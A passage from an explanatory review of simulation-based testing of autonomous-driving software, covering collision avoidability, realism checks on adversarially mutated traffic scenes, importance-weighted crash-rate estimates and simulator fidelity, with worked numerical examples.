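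The simpler model is the driver from the cut-in example, who would crash at a gap of 15 metres. Under this model the collision isn't preventable, even though a faster machine could avoid it. The other model describes a driver who anticipates danger and begins to brake gently before the situation becomes critical. The two models performed rather differently in simulations of 38 real cut-ins that nearly ended in a crash, so the choice of model can determine whether a collision counts as preventable.

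A tester can replay every mutant that the software failed, with either model driving the ego vehicle instead. This gives different companies a common standard, which isn't possible when each retunes its own planner. But the models were designed for motorways, so testers can't use them to judge whether a collision with a pedestrian or at a junction was preventable.

UN rules now extend beyond lane keeping to fully driverless systems. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for such systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must perform at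 least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also show that their virtual test tools are credible, which affects anyone who relies on mutated scenes.

In 2026, a document to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the new requirements was still in draft, with further changes expected in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Britain proposed amending paragraph 5.1.1 of Regulation No. 157 in May. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises the amendment as requiring the system to be free of unreasonable risks to its occupants and other road users, in addition to not causing foreseeable and preventable collisions.

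### Should a tester discard unavoidable collisions?

There is a good case for keeping unavoidable collisions, because the vehicle can still make them less harmful. In the cut-in at 5 metres, an ego vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² from the first instant hits the neighbour at a closing speed of 4.5 m/s instead of 10 m/s. Impact energy is proportional to the square of the closing speed, so braking removes 80% of it. A collision oracle would return the same result whether or not the ego vehicle braked.

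An unavoidable collision can also be the ego vehicle's fault if it wasn't cautious enough earlier. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 0.6 seconds and braking at 6.5 m/s², an ego vehicle at 15 m/s needs 26 metres to stop, so a check that starts when the pedestrian appears would classify the collision as unavoidable. But the ego vehicle's mistake was to pass the van so fast, since at 8 m/s it would have stopped in 9.7 metres.

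Ghodsi and colleagues add that very hard scenes can still help compare driving systems, even if nobody expects a system to pass them all.

These are good reasons to keep the runs, but they don't justify counting them as ordinary failures. A tester can report them separately and compare the speed at impact with the lowest speed that was physically possible. To test for early caution, the tester can start the replay further back, but there has to be a limit, because with enough warning the ego vehicle could avoid any collision by staying parked. One reasonable limit is to accept only caution that would also make sense in the seed, where nobody steps out. That would include slowing down beside a van near a busy crossing, but not crawling past every parked car.

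## How can one tell whether a mutated scene is realistic?

A mutated scene can pass a test for avoidability and still show driving that would never occur on a road. "Realistic" can mean three things. Motion is physically possible if a real vehicle could carry it out. Behaviour is plausible if some driver, even a drunk or distracted one, might do it in that situation. A scene resembles recorded traffic if its speeds, gaps and manoeuvres are common in recordings. The table shows how these three judgements can differ.

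| Neighbour's motion | Physically possible? | Plausible behaviour? | Resembles recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 5 m/s², as recorded, after a mutation has iced the road | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follows its recorded path into an ego vehicle that has stopped in plain view | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gains 3 m/s and loses it again every two seconds on an empty road | Yes | No | No |
| Runs a red light at 15 m/s | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

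A driver who runs a red light is rare but realistic. A tester can separately estimate how often such drivers appear, which is called exposure.

### Limits on acceleration and jerk

Physical limits are the easiest to check. Zeng and colleagues cap the acceleration, turning rate and sideways acceleration of every road user they edit. Their pedestrians can't move faster than 3.5 m/s or accelerate harder than 2 m/s², and the limits for cyclists are 12 m/s and 3 m/s².

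Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Drivers press the brake pedal gradually, so braking takes time to build up. The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157 reaches 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds, a jerk of about 13 m/s³. In the first highway mutant, the passing car went from no braking to 4 m/s² instantly. At 13 m/s³, it would have taken about a third of a second to reach that braking level, and after three seconds the car would have been 1.8 metres further ahead. If the ego vehicle held its speed, the gap would then be 4.8 metres instead of 3. An unrealistic jerk can therefore turn a near miss into a collision, even when the acceleration is modest.

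### Smoothness, and neighbours that respond

Limits cover only the extremes of a neighbour's motion, so realism can also be judged by how smooth its whole speed profile is. Lu and colleagues measured smoothness for DynNPC, their 2024 tool that plans each neighbour's speed during the run. They calculated the standard deviation of the speed changes and used an algorithm to count "change points", where the pattern of a speed profile shifts.

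The evaluation compared DynNPC with four tools that fix the neighbours' behaviour before the run. The four include CRISCO, which builds scenarios from patterns found in real traffic, and BehAVExplor, which searches for scenarios in which the ego vehicle behaves in new ways. The table gives the results for Apollo 8.0 on a straight road, including the share of violations that the ego vehicle caused.

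| Method | Standard deviation of speed changes | Change points | Violations caused by the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-FUZZER | 2.08 | 24.4 | 15% |
| AutoFuzz | 0.18 | 0.4 | 17% |
| CRISCO | 0.01 | 0.0 | 49% |
| BehAVExplor | 0.33 | 3.3 | 74% |
| DynNPC | 0.12 | 2.8 | 81% |

AV-FUZZER's neighbours clearly changed speed far more abruptly than the others. The paper gives the count of 24 for "speed sequences" without specifying whether that means one neighbour or all the neighbours in a scenario. AV-FUZZER assigns a new manoeuvre every five seconds, so a neighbour gets at most six in a 30-second run. The 24 may therefore be a total for several cars.

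Smooth driving isn't necessarily realistic. CRISCO's neighbours scored best on smoothness because they drove at nearly constant speed, which real drivers seldom do for long. The researchers also didn't measure the smoothness of recorded drivers in the same way, so the table can't show how much variation is normal. Smoothness also doesn't predict who causes a violation. AutoFuzz's neighbours drove smoothly, but they often appeared in unreasonable places.

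To decide who caused each violation, Lu and colleagues first used DIAVIO, a diagnosis tool based on a language model. For collisions, they also used ACAV, which traces the chain of causes back to a faulty module. They examined the remaining cases by hand, using the recorded paths and traffic lights. They treated three kinds of collision as typical of unreasonable driving by nearby vehicles: rear-ending a stopped ego vehicle, cutting in abruptly at short range, and running a red light at high speed. But all of these happen on real roads, so the share of violations caused by the ego vehicle measures blame and is only an indirect measure of realism.

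### What makes DynNPC's neighbours more reasonable?

DynNPC runs the simulation in steps of a tenth of a second. Whenever a neighbour finishes a manoeuvre, the tool lists the manoeuvres its rules allow and gives priority to one whose path crosses the ego vehicle's expected path. A neighbour must signal before changing lanes, stay off solid lines and stop at red lights. On the straight road, each neighbour changed manoeuvre 3.25 times per run on average.

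The high share of violations caused by the ego vehicle doesn't come from the genetic algorithm. When the researchers replaced the algorithm with random starting conditions, the share was still 79% on the straight road and 80% at a crossroads, compared with 81% and 82% for the full tool. The algorithm helped find more violations, and about twice as many kinds.

The rules seem to matter at least as much as the responses. The researchers tested limits of 20 and 40 metres, as well as the default 30, on lane changes and braking near the ego vehicle. The table shows averages from 12-hour runs on the two roads, except for the last column, which gives the total from all runs.

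| Minimum distance | Scenarios run | Violations | Caused by the ego vehicle | False alarms | Kinds of ego-caused violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 772 | 405 | 142 | 65% | 14 |
| 30 m | 707 | 138 | 117 | 19% | 20 |
| 40 m | 512 | 83 | 79 | 5% | 11 |

The false-alarm share at 30 metres is the average of the two roads' shares, so it doesn't exactly match the counts. At 20 metres, the neighbours responded to the ego vehicle as before, but it caused only 35% of the violations, less than the averages for CRISCO (40%) and BehAVExplor (65%), whose neighbours can't respond. Evidently, neighbours that respond during the run also need a sensible distance rule.

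The strictest rule, 40 metres, nearly eliminated false alarms, but the tool also found fewer genuine faults, partly because it ran far fewer scenarios at that distance. The ego vehicle caused a violation in 18% of scenarios at 20 metres, 16% at 30 and 15% at 40, a much smaller decline than in the totals. The drop from 20 kinds of fault to 11 is more worrying, although running fewer scenarios probably contributed to that too. In one kind missing at 40 metres, a neighbouring vehicle signalled and changed lanes lawfully, and Apollo then braked too late. This kind was also missing at 20 metres, perhaps because a lane change that close counts as the neighbouring vehicle's fault.

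### Distance from recorded driving

A tester can also compare a whole set of mutants with recordings. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average amount by which one has to shift the values in one distribution to obtain the other. For two samples of n values each, sort both and average the differences:

W = (1/n) Σ |x_i − y_i|,

where x_i and y_i are the i-th smallest values. Suppose recorded cars have accelerations of −1, 0 and 1 m/s², and mutated cars have −4, 0 and 1. The differences are 3, 0 and 0, so the distance is 1 m/s². If the mutated cars had −2, −1 and 0 instead, each difference would be 1, and the distance would again be 1 m/s². One hard stop and slightly stronger braking by everyone thus give the same result.

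Zeng and colleagues applied this measure to neighbours in their valid braking and cut-in mutants, sampling acceleration and jerk twice a second. As baselines, they also compared the unedited seeds with the recordings, and two random halves of the recordings with each other.

| Compared with recorded driving | nuScenes, acceleration (m/s²) | nuScenes, jerk (m/s³) | CommonRoad, acceleration (m/s²) | CommonRoad, jerk (m/s³) |
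|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the recordings | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Neighbours in the seeds | 0.47 | 1.51 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Edited neighbours in the mutants | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.68 |

The edited neighbours' accelerations were much further from ordinary driving than the two halves were from each other. This is unsurprising because, as the researchers note, an attack isn't typical driving. If a car's acceleration otherwise averages zero, the one second of hard braking in a braking mutant lowers its five-second average by at least 0.7 m/s². The Wasserstein distance between two distributions can't be smaller than the difference between their averages, so much of the measured distance may come from the dangerous driving that the test requires.

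On nuScenes, jerk in the mutants was closer to that of recorded driving than jerk in the seeds was. A trained model had generated the seeds with jittery motion, which the editing smoothed. On CommonRoad, the neighbours in the seeds followed recorded motion, so their jerk was much closer to that of recorded driving from the start.

The neighbours' accelerations were also about equally far from recorded ones in the researchers' mutants and in those of the rival method that adds up hand-written scores, even though the rival method made larger edits. This comparison covers only scenes where both methods produced a valid mutant.

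Pooling the values also discards their order and context. A car that brakes for a red light and one that brakes for no reason can have identical accelerations. To identify the second car's braking as unrealistic, a measure has to account for the road and the other traffic.

### Likelihood under a learned traffic model

One can use a learned traffic model to judge whether a mutated scene is realistic, because it predicts how road users will move, given the map and one another's recent motion. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduces STRIVE, a mutation tool that uses such a model. The model represents each road user's next six seconds of motion as a list of 32 numbers. One network estimates which numbers are likely in the current scene, and another turns the numbers of all road users into paths.

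The likelihood of these numbers is used to measure plausibility. The score is usually the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so a higher score means less likely motion. For example, if one of the numbers follows the standard normal distribution, a value of 0 has a score of 0.9 and a value of 3 has a score of 5.4, so 3 is about 90 times less likely than 0.

STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and proceeds in four steps:

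1. Keep the first two seconds as recorded.
2. Adjust the numbers of all the neighbours to bring one of them into collision with the ego vehicle.
3. During this search, penalise unlikely numbers, large departures from the recording, collisions between neighbours, and driving off the road.
4. If the ego vehicle crashes, search for a path that would have avoided the collision, and discard the scene if there is none.

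The search gives the most weight to whichever neighbour is closest to hitting the ego vehicle, so the attacker isn't fixed in advance. The other neighbours can adjust their motion around the attacker.

The researchers tested a simple rule-based planner that could not change lanes. It crashed 1.2% of the time in the unmodified scenes and 27.4% of the time in STRIVE's versions. They found a safe path for 87% of those crashes. When they later used scenes of this kind to tune the planner, most of the head-on collisions happened under every setting they tried. The researchers attribute this to the planner's inability to change lanes, so the search had exposed a real limitation.

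The STRIVE paper also compared its method with a search that changed only one neighbour's acceleration and steering, without a traffic model. For this test, the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path. The table covers the 139 scenes in which both methods caused a collision.

| Measure | STRIVE | Search without a traffic model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's average acceleration | 0.98 m/s² | 2.00 m/s² |
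| Attacker leaves the drivable area | 10.8% | 16.5% |
| Distance from the most similar recorded path | 0.72 m | 0.97 m |
| Negative log-likelihood | 323 | 963 |
| Scenes with a safe path | 83.5% | 73.4% |

The first three rows are the best evidence that the traffic model made the attackers more realistic. The likelihood comparison is partly circular, because STRIVE searches for motion that its own model rates as likely. The same model also helps find the safe paths. Even with the model, one attacker in nine drove off the road.

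### Comparison with real crashes

Since mutants are meant to be dangerous, it makes sense to compare them with real crashes as well as ordinary traffic. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) compared 1,049 collisions from DeepScenario, a public dataset of scenarios generated by searching for failures in Apollo, with 282 reports that companies had filed in California after crashes in autonomous mode.

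| Condition or type of collision | California reports | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5% | 49% |
| Dark, with street lights | 33% | 50% |
| Unusual road conditions, such as roadworks | 3% | 0% |
| Rear-end collision | 63% | 41% |
| Sideswipe | 17% | 35% |
| Vehicle hits pedestrian | 0.4% | 10% |

The differences are large, but they don't show that individual scenes are unrealistic. DeepScenario used rain and clear weather equally often by design, a reasonable way to cover both. The California figures also depend on where and when companies tested. It rained on 19% of days in San Francisco in 2023, so the 5% could mean that companies avoided rain, or that most hours of a rainy day are dry.

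To compare individual scenes, Song and colleagues then encoded each attribute as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the value that applied, and measured the straight-line distance between scenes. For instance, two scenes that differ only in the weather are √2 apart before any further processing. They found that DeepScenario's collisions were similar to the real ones by this measure.

This result is weak evidence of realism, because the encoding covers only weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. Two rear-end collisions on a clear, dry day have a distance of zero, even if the neighbouring vehicle was braking normally in one and jumping between speeds in the other. A better comparison would include the vehicles' motion before impact.

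### Ratings by people and language models

People can also judge scenes directly. A fair test would mix mutants with recordings without telling raters which is which. If the raters did no better than guessing, the mutants would at least look like real traffic. Song and colleagues used human judgement more informally, by interviewing DeepScenario's first author about their results. The author confirmed that the simulator had realism problems; for example, it could throw a car into the air after a collision. The interview helps explain the dataset's limits but is not an independent rating.

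Language models could rate far more scenes than people can, if their answers are reliable. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveRLR, which tests how stable these ratings are. The tool slightly changes the position, rotation or speed of neighbouring vehicles, describes the scene in words, and asks a model several times whether it is realistic. It then calculates a success rate and a robustness score, which runs from −5 to 20 and is higher when the ratings are more consistent and confident.

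| Model | Success rate | Robustness score | Lowest and highest score by road |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 10.7 | 7.2 to 16.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80% | 12.4 | 11.8 to 13.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 12.9 | 9.1 to 17.1 |

Robustness varied considerably with the road, especially for GPT-5 and Mistral Small, and also with the weather. GPT-5 scored 13.4 on sunny days and 8.7 on rainy nights. A tester who filtered scenes with such a model could therefore reject more on one road than on another for no good reason. Newer models may be more consistent.

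A more basic problem with the success rate is that Wu and colleagues assumed all their scenes were realistic. They did so because the scenes came from DeepScenario, whose generator applied realism constraints. A model that always answered "realistic" would then presumably get a perfect score. GPT-5's lower rate might mean that it was worse at the task or that it detected real flaws. Finding out which would require scenes that are known to be unrealistic.

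Some of the mutations may be large. In the paper's example, the tool multiplies a position by 1.01. A car whose coordinate is 10 metres from the map's origin moves 10 centimetres, but one at 500 metres moves 5 metres, more than the width of a lane. A change in the model's answer could then be correct. Moving every car the same small distance would test stability better.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the robustness score could guide the generation of new scenes. This seems premature because a search that maximises the score would also favour scenes that the model confidently misjudges.

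### Do realism filters remove the drivers who cause crashes?

DynNPC's distance rule shows that a filter can remove many false alarms. But a filter learned from ordinary traffic may also remove reckless driving, because such driving is rare in its training data. For example, if 1 in 100,000 manoeuvres leads to a crash, a filter that rejects the least likely 1 in 1,000 could reject every manoeuvre that leads to a crash and still accept 99.9% of recorded driving.

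Two research teams saw signs that a learned traffic model can make dangerous scenes harder to create. Rempe and colleagues found it difficult to make a neighbour hit the ego vehicle when the penalty for unlikely motion was large, because the traffic model had never been trained on a collision. They made the penalty up to 200 times weaker for the neighbour most likely to hit it and kept it strong for everyone else. Zeng and colleagues used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into motion in many small steps. They first edited neighbours during this process, but each further step pulled the edited neighbours back towards normal driving, so they edited the finished scene instead.

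These observations show that learned models tend to reject dangerous motion. They don't show how often a model would reject the driving that leads to real crashes, because a search generated the motion in both cases, and some of it may have been unrealistic.

Hand-written rules can also exclude real dangers. Lu and colleagues write that a driving system should cope with "rule-breaking NPCs", yet their own NPCs never run a red light. Rempe and colleagues discouraged collisions from behind and left them out when tuning their planner, partly because they considered them unrealistic. But rear-end collisions make up 63% of the California reports, although that figure doesn't show which vehicle was in front. A scene in which the car is hit from behind may not help much in judging the planner, but that doesn't make it unrealistic.

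Collisions between neighbours are another example. In two of the failures DynNPC found, two neighbours crashed into each other and stopped, and Apollo then hit them because it misjudged the wreck. STRIVE penalises such collisions, and Zeng and colleagues require an edited neighbour to stay at least 0.3 metres from other traffic, so both methods would tend to exclude such scenes. Yet any driving system should be able to stop for a crash ahead.

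The objection is therefore a good reason not to use likelihood under ordinary traffic as a pass/fail test for the attacker, but a weaker reason to stop measuring it. A tester can reject motion that breaks physical limits, require uninvolved neighbours to behave like ordinary traffic, and record the attacker's likelihood as a label. An engineer can then start with failures that involve fairly normal driving and look at the stranger ones later.

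A more direct test of any filter would be to reconstruct real crashes and count how many it rejects. None of these teams did this. The California reports could supply some of the cases, but a tester would need detailed paths and speeds for every vehicle, which may require video or sensor recordings.

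## What do failures in mutated scenes say about risk on real roads?

A planner that fails on 20% of mutants does not have a 20% chance of failing on the road, because testers choose mutants that are hard. Even a realistic mutant may show a situation most drivers never meet. To estimate risk, a tester also has to know each situation's exposure, which is how often it occurs.

If situation i occurs e_i times per kilometre and the ego vehicle fails in a share f_i of cases, the risk per kilometre is

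R = Σ e_i f_i.

In an invented example, a neighbouring vehicle cuts in closely and brakes hard once every 100,000 kilometres, and the ego vehicle fails 20% of the time. Ordinary cut-ins occur once every 10 kilometres, and the ego vehicle fails in 1 of every 100,000 of them. The hard cut-ins then cause two failures per million kilometres and the ordinary ones cause one, so a third of the risk comes from a situation that the ego vehicle almost always handles.

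Each f_i has to be the failure rate for the situation as it occurs on real roads. Mutated cut-ins are usually tighter than real ones, so their failure rate can't be used directly as f_i.

### Weighting each failure

Importance weighting corrects for the way the tester selected the scenes. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) sets out the idea for driving. Each result counts by its weight,

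w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of scene x in real traffic and q(x) is the probability that the test method generates it. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by the number of all runs.

Suppose 20 of 100 mutants fail, and the tester generated each failing scene 1,000 times as often as it occurs in real traffic. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is

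(20 × 0.001) / 100 = 0.0002,

or 1 in 5,000. The 80 passing runs add nothing to the sum, but a tester who threw them away and divided by 20 would get a figure five times too high. The result is also a probability per scene. If scenes of this kind occur once every 50 kilometres, it corresponds to four failures per million kilometres.

Real weights are rarely equal. If one of the 20 failing scenes were an everyday scene that the tester had not oversampled, its weight would be 1. The estimate would then be about fifty times higher, at about 0.01, and nearly all of it would come from that single run. A tester should therefore check how much of an estimate depends on the few largest weights.

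### When a weight is unknown or a failure is missing

The real-world probability is often the weakest part of the calculation. In the merge example, the cars collided only if the neighbour's acceleration was between about 0.8 and 1.8 m/s². If real drivers' accelerations at this merge follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², about 5% of them fall in the dangerous band. If the standard deviation is 0.3 m/s², only 0.4% do. More simulation can't settle which figure is right, because that depends on how people drive.

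Errors also multiply when a scene involves many decisions. If a tester overestimates the real-world probability of each of ten manoeuvres by 20%, the scene's weight is about six times too high.

In a genetic search like AV-FUZZER's, the probability of generating a particular scene is also unknown, because it depends on the whole history of the search. A tester can still use such a search to find dangerous scenes, then draw new ones from a distribution with known probabilities and weight those.

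Weighting can't make up for a type of failure that the method never generates. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) states that q(x) must be above zero for every scene that can occur and in which the vehicle can fail. Suppose the 100 mutants contained only cars, while pedestrians cause a failure in 1 of every 1,000 real scenes. The true failure probability would be 0.0012, but the estimate would stay near 0.0002 however many mutants the tester ran. For the same reason, SCENORITA's results can't account for wrong-way drivers.

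### How many runs a rare failure takes

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how rare failures, defined as collisions, were in one simple simulation. A rule-based ego vehicle enters a crossroads from the south while one other vehicle approaches from any of the four roads. The ego vehicle's measurements of the other vehicle's position and speed contain random errors.

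The researchers ran random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks to collect a reference set of failures. They also trained a diffusion model to generate measurement errors that lead to collisions. In each round of training, they generated a batch of error sequences with the model and trained it on the 10% that came closest to a collision. This method changes the ego vehicle's measurements rather than the other driver's behaviour, but the statistical problem is the same as for mutated motion.

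| Other vehicle comes from | Random simulations | Failures | Failures per million random runs | Failure rate with the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1.5 | 21.3% |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 22 | 0.9% |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 92 | 1.6% |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 757 | 0.5% |

The four situations together took 770.7 million simulations and produced 5,020 failures. The south situation accounts for 92% of the simulations. A follow-up paper, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer's *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), rounds the total to 800 million simulations.

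The last two columns show how misleading an unweighted failure rate can be. Under random errors, the south is the safest direction and the north is the most dangerous, but the diffusion model produces by far the highest failure rate in the south and the lowest in the north. An engineer who ranked the four situations by the generated failure rate would start with the south, where the risk is lowest.

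The diffusion model is still useful for finding examples, since it produced a collision in about one of five southern runs. But its coverage, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the variety in the reference failures it captured, was 0.90 in the north and only 0.43 in the west. The follow-up paper's version generates samples about 90 times as fast. In the north, its failure rate rose from 0.5% to 2.3%, but its coverage fell to 0.20.

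### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing, one of the baselines in the AV-FUZZER experiments, searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) justifies this goal by noting that in many systems a search can almost always find some failure, but failures are not equally likely.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. At each step, a learning agent chooses the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements. It pays a penalty of

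log(1 + M)

for each step, where M is the distance of the chosen action from the average one, measured in standard deviations. If no collision has happened by the end, it pays a much larger penalty. The agent thus learns to cause a collision with actions that are as ordinary as possible. It exploited a real weakness in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road.

The penalty only stands in for probability, and it can rank events wrongly. For example, under a normal distribution, three actions that are each 1 standard deviation from the average are about 20 times as likely as one action 3 standard deviations away followed by two average ones. But the penalty is 2.1 for the three moderate actions and 1.4 for the sequence with the extreme one, so it would steer the agent toward the sudden, less likely action.

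Adaptive stress testing also doesn't give a failure rate, because it returns a likely failure and the total risk depends on all possible failures. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that in practice the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

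Leaving probability out of the search can also produce very unlikely failures. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) tested a left turn across another car's path. Random sampling produced failures in 0.8% of runs. Making rare disturbances more common produced more failures, but the additional ones were extremely unlikely. A method that estimated in advance which actions would lead to failure produced failures in 17% of runs, and those failures were still fairly likely.

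Some practitioners want searches for critical scenarios to account for how likely each scenario is. Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 people at seven companies in Sweden in 2022 for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023). Few had used search-based methods to find critical scenarios. Two colleagues at one company warned that a search could return unrealistic or extremely unlikely scenes, and wanted it to include the probability of occurrence, perhaps taken from recorded driving. An interviewee at another company also wanted probability included, during the search rather than as a check afterwards.

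Others were less concerned. One said the field still needed more critical scenarios. Another argued that scenes never observed today should still be tested because traffic changes, as it did when electric scooters arrived. The study included too few interviews to show how common each view is. The two views are compatible if testers keep the unlikely scenes but don't let them dominate an estimate of risk.

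### From weighted crashes to a crash rate

Feng and colleagues built importance weighting into the simulated traffic. Most of the time, the neighbours follow a model fitted to recorded driving. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous neighbour makes a hostile manoeuvre. The method divides each action's natural probability by its probability in the test, then multiplies these ratios across all moments to get the run's weight. Suppose a neighbour would naturally cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the test raises this to 1 in 10. The run's weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000 if the neighbour cuts in and grows by about 11% if it stays in its lane.

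The researchers trained the network to make the weighted estimate precise rather than to cause as many crashes as possible. They call the method dense reinforcement learning because it trains only on critical moments. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps from training.

A simulated vehicle made 400-metre drives along a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32% of drives in the trained traffic and in 1.58 of every 10 million in natural traffic, so the unweighted rate from trained traffic was about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within their precision, but the natural-traffic figure rests on only about 37 crashes in 234 million drives, so an error of 10 or 20% could have gone unnoticed. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, the method needed 91,000 drives on average, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

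The same group later applied the approach to Autoware.Universe, the current generation of Autoware. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the software crashes once every 330 miles in simulated city traffic, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. In separate tests with preset scenes, it collided in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. Both figures can be correct because only the crash rate per mile accounts for how often a vehicle encounters each situation.

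*TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the simulator, reported that the software crashed once every 240 miles, or 2,000 times the human rate. The difference between that ratio and the later paper's 1,000 comes more from the human baseline than from the software's results. The earlier paper assumed 1.86 human crashes per million miles and the later one assumed 3.00, so a ratio to human driving needs its baseline stated.

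These estimates depend on realistic background traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, then adjusts these chances until the mix of crashes resembles real records. The simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the records. This helps confirm that the tuning worked but is weak evidence that the model would be accurate in another city. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) reports a similarly close match for one roundabout, where police reports covered five years of crashes. Few testers have such records for every place they simulate.

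### Chosen scenarios or random miles?

A tester could avoid weights by driving random miles, in simulation or on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compared this with scenario-based testing and found that neither is always better at making a vehicle safer.

They consider a single fault that disappears once a test reveals it. If the fault can appear in any kind of situation, chosen scenarios are better than random ones whenever each is more likely to trigger it. If the fault appears in only one kind of situation, whether chosen scenarios are better depends on how common that situation is.

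To see the size of the effect, suppose there are ten kinds of situation and the fault causes a failure in 1% of scenes of one kind. A tester with 1,000 tests can either draw scenes at random from real driving or run 100 tests of each kind.

| Share of driving made up by the faulty kind | Chance that random driving finds the fault | Chance that equal testing finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
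| 50% | 99% | 63% |

Equal testing is far better at finding the fault in the rare situation, but that fault causes only a fiftieth as many failures on the road. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing many such faults may improve safety less than fixing one common fault. Likewise, a mutation search that finds 50 new failures could leave the risk almost unchanged.

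### When the simulator is wrong

Even a correctly weighted estimate describes risk in the simulator, which may differ from risk on real roads. Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated and a road estimate into chance variation in the simulated runs, chance variation in the road runs, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the chance variation in the simulated runs.

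Risk Estimation Fidelity is a proposed measure of whether a simulator's estimated failure probability matches the estimate from real roads. A simulator passes if the two are within a tolerance ε of each other with a confidence of at least 1 − α. In an invented example, 17 of 500 road scenes contain a near miss (3.4%), compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the confidence is 83%, below the required 95%, so the simulator fails. An improved version with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs just passes.

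In this example, the simulation adds no precision. After 50,000 further simulated runs, the researchers allow for the tolerance and conclude that the road rate lies between 0.7% and 5.0%, but the original 500 road scenes alone give a range of 1.8% to 5.0%. The tolerance also has to be small compared with the rate of the event being measured. If real crashes occur in one scene per million, a simulator that never produced a crash would pass with a tolerance of 2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also note that two similar rates can come from quite different failures.

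Even within one simulator, repeated runs of the same test case can end differently. Liu and colleagues ran each preset test case three times and counted it as failed if any run ended in a collision. When an oncoming vehicle drifted into the ego vehicle's lane, the reported collision share of 71.24% corresponds to 109 of 153 runs. Since 109 isn't a multiple of three, at least one case must have had both collisions and passes. The same is true of unprotected left turns, with 7 collisions in 273 runs, and of merging into a roundabout, with 8 in 120. The figures don't show whether the simulator or the driving software caused the variation.

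Three runs can easily miss an occasional failure. A scene that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all three, and a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running mutants more often than seeds can also make a mutation look harmful when it has no effect. Suppose the seed and the mutant both fail 10% of the time. A tester who runs each seed once and each mutant three times, and counts a scene as failed if any run fails, will record failure rates of about 10% for seeds and 27% for mutants.

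Other failures disappear when the simulation changes, as most rear collisions did in the SimNet comparison once the surrounding traffic could react. A test track removes further sources of error, because the car has real brakes, steering and delays. Feng and colleagues drove a real car running Autoware on two tracks, with simulated traffic around it. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Because the traffic was simulated, these tests can't reveal errors in the traffic model.

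Liu and colleagues' track tests were smaller and meant to show that the approach was practical. A Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software passed two kinds of test, one with a vehicle and one with a vulnerable road user. The simulated tests used Autoware instead, so the Tesla's results don't show how many simulated failures would recur on a track.

A tester could measure this by replaying a random sample of simulated runs on a track, including some that passed. A failure that occurs only in simulation wastes an engineer's time, but a danger that the simulator misses can injure someone. Matching simulated and real conditions on a large scale remains unfinished, and *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) lists it as a future aim.

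### What an honest test report states

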